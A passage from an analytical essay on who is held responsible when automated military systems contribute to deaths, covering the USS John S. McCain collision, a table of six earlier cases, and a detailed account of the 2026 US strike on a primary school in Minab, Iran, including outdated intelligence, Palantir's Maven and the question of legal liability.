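Two months later another destroyer, the USS John S. McCain, hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touchscreen controls let the crew transfer control of steering and speed between stations on the bridge. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed, but the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, and the second sailor, who didn't realise that the two propellers were on separate controls, slowed only one of them. The ship turned into the tanker's path.

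The Navy at first blamed the crew, and *Machine Failing* criticises its report for noting that the software had performed flawlessly. Civilian investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board put more weight on poor training and oversight, and on a design that allowed one station to unintentionally take over steering from another. The Navy's own review acknowledged that designers tended "to add automation" without considering how it would affect operators used to older systems. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones.

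By then the Navy had already punished the people on the ship. Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction, received a reprimand, forfeited some pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer who had trained sailors on the steering controls also pleaded guilty and lost a rank. After the collisions, the Navy also removed the commander of its Seventh Fleet and two of his senior subordinates, but it doesn't appear to have punished anyone for choosing or approving the controls. The chief petty officer's case comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, because he had failed to teach people to use a system that the Navy later decided to change.

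Pyle wants to extend the tradition to autonomous ships. If a system misidentifies an approaching vessel and doesn't wake the captain, she argues, the captain should answer for it just as if a human officer had made the mistake. She reasons that a machine follows its programming, so it should be more predictable than a tired lieutenant. She also thinks this responsibility would deter captains from using machines whose behaviour is uncertain.

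The McCain's controls are a good reason to doubt the point about predictability, because they worked as programmed and still surprised everyone on the bridge. Punishment also deters only people who have a choice, and a captain can't refuse the steering system that came with the ship. Removing a captain who had neglected to train the crew on it would be reasonable, but a conviction would be harder to justify if the crew had received the training the Navy prescribed.

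### Which pattern do the cases support?

| Case | Deaths | What the machine reported | Known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 290 | Correct data, poorly displayed | None |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | False identifications | None announced |
| Kunduz | At least 42 | A wrong location, then the right one | Administrative action against 16 people |
| Kabul | 10 | Video that people misread | None |
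| Fitzgerald | 7 | Data that the crew used badly | Captain removed and censured, bridge officer convicted |
| McCain | 10 | Confusing information about who was steering | Captain and chief petty officer convicted |

Punishment seems to depend largely on the setting. The number of deaths clearly doesn't predict it, and neither does whether the machine was right. After a collision, the Navy holds the captain responsible for the outcome itself. After a mistaken attack, investigators ask whether the decision looked reasonable at the time, and they seldom punish anyone unless they can name a broken rule. If the Navy had applied its collision standard to the Vincennes, Rogers would almost certainly have lost his command.

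The argument for the difference is that collisions are nearly always avoidable, whereas a captain who hesitates in combat may lose the ship. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy removed and reprimanded the captain, Glenn Brindel, for failing to defend his ship. Commanders then received clearer authority to fire first, and Fogarty listed the attack among the influences on Rogers's decision. Captains in the Gulf in 1988 knew that the Navy had punished a colleague for waiting. This justifies leniency about the last few minutes before Rogers fired, but hardly applies to his choice to chase gunboats.

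No service appears to have punished the people who designed or bought the equipment in any of these cases, even when it later changed the design. This is the most relevant finding for AI, but the evidence is only that no such punishment was announced.

These six cases were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how armed forces usually respond. Publicity may also affect the result, as it did for Lustig and perhaps at Kunduz. Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation for The New York Times, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, provides a better sample. Khan obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible and recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of those cases. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary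 action.

These were initial assessments, so they may not include discipline that came later, but they suggest that Kunduz was the exception and Kabul was much closer to normal. A Central Command spokesman told Khan that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline. That is a fair standard if someone has checked whether the mistake was honest and the information was the best available, but in these records, officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

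The evidence about honours is weaker still. The public knows about the Vincennes medals in such detail partly because a newspaper investigated them. People involved in the other cases may have received comparable awards, since services routinely decorate officers at the end of a tour, and citations like Rogers's would not reveal a link to the failure. Failures that kill nobody also attract less attention. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The aircrew survived, and few people outside the Navy could name the ship.

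## Who has answered for the school strike in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) ranks the strike among the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. By late November the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry, and nobody was publicly known to have been punished.

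Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from satellite images, UN investigators and unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, so parts of the account could still change.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building used to belong to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The rest of the base was still in use and a lawful target. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the Iranians separated the building from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. They put up a fence, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites satellite images in which a wall appears between February and September 2016. The school also had a website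 with photographs of girls in uniform.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as military. An analyst reportedly noticed as early as 2019 that this had changed, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, and the correction never reached the people who planned the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes this account to a September 2026 Bloomberg report, which cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The Los Angeles Times also reported the missed note.

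In the last days of February, the military received an order for an extensive attack. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used the DIA's data to create the strike coordinates without checking whether it was current. American doctrine requires that check during target development, and it tells officers to review all the available intelligence rather than accept a database label. Military lawyers also review targets, but as Just Security points out, a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have discovered the mistake.

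The teams that the Pentagon set up to reduce civilian harm under Lloyd Austin, the previous defence secretary, might also have caught the error. His successor, Pete Hegseth, cut their staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in the whole department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. A team of ten could have spent the months before the war listing schools and clinics next to Iranian bases, even though it could not have examined every target on the first day. Kumar asks whether the school was on any such "no-strike" list and, if it was, why nobody consulted the list.

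The most damaging leak came in July, when CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), a summary by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. A warning that an entry is old doesn't identify the building as a school, and if most entries carried one, commanders may have got used to ignoring them. Still, they would have known before the war that they had a problem with outdated intelligence.

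The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff draw up and vet target lists. With Maven, this took minutes instead of hours. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer for each target, since many people worked at once and could prepare some targets in advance. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it didn't.

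It isn't publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only carried over the DIA's label. If it only carried over the label, the software would not have created the error, but Just Security warns that it could have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". It also isn't publicly known who approved the target, how long that officer had to decide, or what the officer saw on the screen.

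The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). This does not fit easily with the account above. If it is right, somebody was considering this particular site shortly before the strike. They may have been in a hurry, because a commander can leave, but they also had an excellent reason to look at a recent image of it.

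### The strike and the death toll

American officials said the attacks across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. Amnesty International (2026) reports that the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there.

Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Erfan mentions only two missiles, which struck the school and its grounds, and writes that a few children in the prayer room survived. The difference matters for blame. If anyone at Central Command could see the result of the first explosion before the next missile arrived, they had a chance to reconsider. If officers had programmed all the missiles in advance, the decision not to look again was made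 earlier, possibly by someone else.

The Americans probably hit the building they had aimed at, believing it to be part of the base. Kumar writes that several of the impacts in the compound were in the middle of buildings, and that one was on the roof of a medical clinic. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door.

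Estimates of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. In March Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, spoke of "a reported 168" pupils, teachers and others killed, according to OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), and Iranian state media gave the same number. Just Security gave at least 165, and Kumar at least 175. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* and O'Connor both give 156. O'Connor says that 120 of the dead were children, while Erfan gives at least 123 children. The UN mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves at least 156 killed at the school. The United States denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The lower figure is probably safer, but nobody has published a final count.

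### Competing explanations

President Trump, the UN and several news organisations, among them The New York Times, Semafor, CNN and Bloomberg, have offered explanations since February:

| When | Who | Explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the strike | Trump | Iran did it | Official statement, contradicted by the evidence |
| 11 March | The New York Times | American forces did it, using old data | Leak from a preliminary inquiry |
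| March | Semafor | Humans were at fault, not AI | Press report |
| June | Trump | "Nobody" attacked the school on purpose | Official statement, citing an unpublished inquiry |
| July | CNN | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Leak |
| 17 September | UN mission | The United States recklessly failed to verify the target | Published report, which the United States rejects |
| September | Bloomberg | Old intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Leak from an unpublished review |

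In his first explanation, Trump suggested that Iran also had Tomahawks, but Iran is not known to have any (Anzalone, 2026, in *UN Report*). According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts can both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other, because over-reliance on AI is a human failing. If staff expected Maven to catch old data when nobody had designed it to, the software may have worked as its makers intended. Bloomberg's account is still worse for the people who introduced Maven, because it suggests that they let staff drop a check without making sure that anything had replaced it. It also makes the strike an odd example of automation bias, because staff seem to have trusted the lack of a warning from Maven rather than its output.

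Some commentators blamed AI before there was much evidence either way. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, published on 24 March, a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a person relying only on the DIA's old label could have made the same mistake with a paper map. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, is also overstated. Unnamed officials listed AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

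Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. That may be right, but a company can improve a product that wasn't at fault, and people would be foolish to discourage such improvements. Investigators would learn more by asking what Palantir and the Pentagon had told staff that Maven would check. If the manual didn't mention old data, Palantir has a good defence, and whoever trained the staff has more to explain.

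Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and admitted that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). We can learn little about Minab from the first statement unless we know what that human could see. His admission is probably sincere, since a supplier has no right to see classified strike files, but it means Anthropic can't say whether Claude needs correcting.

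### An inquiry without a published result

The Pentagon's inquiry started as what the Army calls a 15-6 investigation, in which a commander appoints someone to establish facts and recommend action. A general outside the chain of command of the people involved led it. Kumar reports that an unnamed official told NPR it would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". Calling the strike a mistake before the inquiry had finished was a little premature, because a prosecutor would most want to know whether it was *only* a mistake.

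KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported on 19 June that the inquiry was in its final stages. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying another CNN report, said that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. By September the Pentagon had elevated the inquiry, and officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation.

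Protecting intelligence sources might justify cutting parts of the report, but it hardly justifies withholding all of it, since the central facts concern an old label on a building visible in public satellite images.

### Did the strike break the law?

The duty of precaution covers only what is feasible, which depends on the time and resources available, and the attackers had plenty of both. The school was a fixed building, its new use was visible in commercial satellite images, and the United States chose the day the war began. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Just Security, this failure would break the law independently of the rule against attacking civilian objects.

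The American version of the rules leaves more room for error. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, people are judged on whether they acted in good faith on the information available to them at the time, and "mere poor military judgment" is not enough by itself for a breach. Since 2023, they have also had to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

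Much then depends on what "available" means. The officers at Central Command apparently couldn't see the analyst's 2019 note, but they could have opened a recent satellite image or searched for the school's name. It would also be strange if a military could make information legally unavailable by failing to connect two databases. Kumar cites commentators who think the duty can extend up the chain of command, because senior commanders can take precautions that junior ones can't. In this case, only someone far more senior than a targeting officer could have connected the systems or kept the civilian-harm team.

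Iran may have failed in its own duty. An introduction to Boothby (2026), *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the question of why the Iranians would place a school next to such a base, and Amnesty International has called on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives where feasible. But a failure by Iran would not excuse the Americans from checking, and a wall and three public entrances would have given anyone who checked at least some help.

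### Why a war crime needs more than a mistake

A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. According to Just Security, a conviction under the Rome Statute is unlikely on the known facts, because the statute requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known the building was a school. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, relies on the broader view that recklessness is enough. On 2 April 2026, more than 100 US-based international lawyers said the strike probably broke the law and could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless.

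In September, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective count as indiscriminate, even if the missile hits the building it was aimed at. The mission described the failure as worse than negligence, and said that the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

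The weak point is the phrase "the United States", because a court can't convict an institution of a war crime by adding up what its members knew. One analyst knew about the school, some commanders may have known that their data was old, and other officers knew that they were working very fast. Together they knew enough to see a serious risk, but a conviction would need at least one person who saw the risk and ordered the strike anyway. CNN's report about the bypassed warnings is the best lead towards such a person. Whether it leads to one depends on what the warnings said, how many there were, and whether any applied to this site.

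Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem. Just Security doubts that commanders knew enough or consciously disregarded clear information, although for military commanders it may be enough that they "should have known." But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and there may not have been one if the officers who planned the strike honestly believed the building was military.

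The UN findings are not binding, but they could be used in later cases. The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. In the statements Gulf News quotes, neither disputes the evidence about the school. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law can't give the public the clarity it wants immediately after civilians die. That seems right for the first few weeks, but by September the main obstacle was that the only party with the strike file wouldn't publish it.

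### Dereliction of duty

American prosecutors would have trouble with a war-crimes charge. In American military law, "wilfully" generally means deliberately. The military code also has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors would have to use ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar quotes, compares applying those offences to a targeting mistake to "forcing a square peg through a round hole".

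According to Just Security, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the military code is the more realistic charge. Prosecutors would need to prove only that a particular person neglected a duty to check, not that anyone meant to hit a school. The leaks suggest several possible defendants, and the case against each is quite different.

The analyst who noticed the school seems to have done the job well. Unless there was a clear rule about where to record such findings, it would be perverse to charge the one person known to have found the mistake. Whoever at the DIA was responsible for keeping the entry up to date would be a better person to charge, if the agency had assigned that duty to anyone in particular. Civilian employees couldn't be charged under Article 92, because it applies only to people subject to the military code.

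The officers who created the coordinates would be the easiest to prosecute. Doctrine required them to verify the target, and according to the leaks, they didn't. They would argue that their superiors gave them too many targets and too little time, and told them, or let them believe, that Maven would catch old data. Only the Pentagon has the facts needed to judge that defence. If checking a satellite image took two minutes and officers skipped it by habit, they neglected their duty. If it took an hour and they had 50 targets to finish by evening, most of the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

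If the report is accurate and the warnings covered Minab, a commander who bypassed them would be more culpable than any of these officers, because the commander would have had more information than the staff and more power to delay.

Hegseth is a civilian, so Article 92 doesn't cover his decision to cut the civilian-harm teams. He also replaced the senior lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. A defence secretary normally answers to the president, Congress and voters for policy choices such as cutting an office. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress have written to ask him how the military limits civilian casualties and what part AI plays in choosing targets. But a court-martial could convict a major under Article 92 for failing to check a building, while Hegseth, who cut the staff meant to help with such checks, received only letters from members of Congress. That would fit the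 pattern Elish describes, although the major might also be at fault.

### What the United States owes

A claim against the state doesn't require a guilty individual, so it matters much less that a criminal court couldn't combine what different people knew. If the United States failed to take feasible precautions, it broke its obligations, regardless of who in the Pentagon was at fault.

Two international lawyers took up these questions in a pair of articles in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the available evidence establishes a violation of international humanitarian law. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* deals with American accountability for the strike. Splitting the analysis this way is sensible, because a state can clearly breach the law even when it is very doubtful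 that any individual is guilty.

According to Kumar, a state that breaks the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must prosecute war crimes by its own forces where appropriate. An internal 15-6 investigation does neither. The United States has often made ex gratia payments to victims without admitting wrongdoing, but these aren't meant to meet the international standard for reparation.

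In July Iran renewed its demand for reparations, according to News Central's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack*. Iran and the United States seem unlikely to agree on a sum while they are still at war. The families of Flight 655's victims waited eight years for a settlement, and one over Minab may be even harder to reach because the American president initially blamed Iran for the attack.

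The United States hasn't officially apologized for the strike. After the Kunduz strike in 2015, President Obama telephoned Médecins Sans Frontières to express his regret. The closest equivalent for Minab may be a remark by Republican senator John Kennedy, who told reporters "I'm just so sorry it happened". The administration had not directly accepted responsibility by September.

### Credit for the first day

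Officials were much quicker to discuss AI's part in the war's successes. In January Hegseth had promised an "AI-first" strategy. Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that advanced AI tools helped leaders to "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster" than the enemy could react. At about the same time, The New York Times reported that his command had hit a school using outdated data.

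Officials also said that AI was unlikely to have caused the error at Minab, according to Just Security. AI could have sped up the strikes without causing this particular mistake. But O'Connor includes the school among the sites hit in a bombardment that Maven made possible. If Maven deserves credit for the pace of that bombardment, it is also relevant to how that pace affected the checking of targets, even if the software worked correctly.

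It is also doubtful how much credit the pace deserves. Within a month, 13,000 targets had been struck. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By Danaher and Nyholm's first condition, the value of the output, hitting 1,000 targets in a day is an achievement only to the extent that the targets were worth hitting.

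None of this has slowed Maven's adoption. The Pentagon has made it a permanent programme, and Central Command has reportedly decided to use more AI to check targets. Checking is a sensible use of AI, because comparing thousands of old database entries with recent satellite images is tedious work that people put off for years, and image-recognition software can easily find a painted playground. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

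The new checks will help only if somebody acts on what they find. If CNN's report is right, the old database already produced warnings, and commanders bypassed them. Ten times as many warnings from Maven would not have saved the school from those commanders, and might have made them more used to ignoring warnings. Lewis thinks the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", and the military can't do that for the public while it keeps its report secret. Rehiring some of the people whose job was to insist that warnings be read would also help.

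### Discipline, awards and promotions

As of late November 2026, no reprimand, removal from command or criminal charge over Minab was publicly known. Minor administrative measures are often private, so some may have been taken, and the Pentagon could still act when it closes the inquiry. It announced discipline within about seven months of Kunduz, and by October more time than that had passed since Minab.

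No medal or promotion has been publicly linked to the strike either. Some of the people involved may well receive awards for the opening of the campaign, and their citations could omit the school, as Captain Rogers's omitted the airliner. To avoid repeating that episode, a board could wait for the inquiry's findings before approving the awards.

The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 has the best claim to credit that has emerged so far. The analyst's note had no effect on the operation because nobody had connected the two systems, so under current rules the analyst would have little chance of receiving an "R" device.
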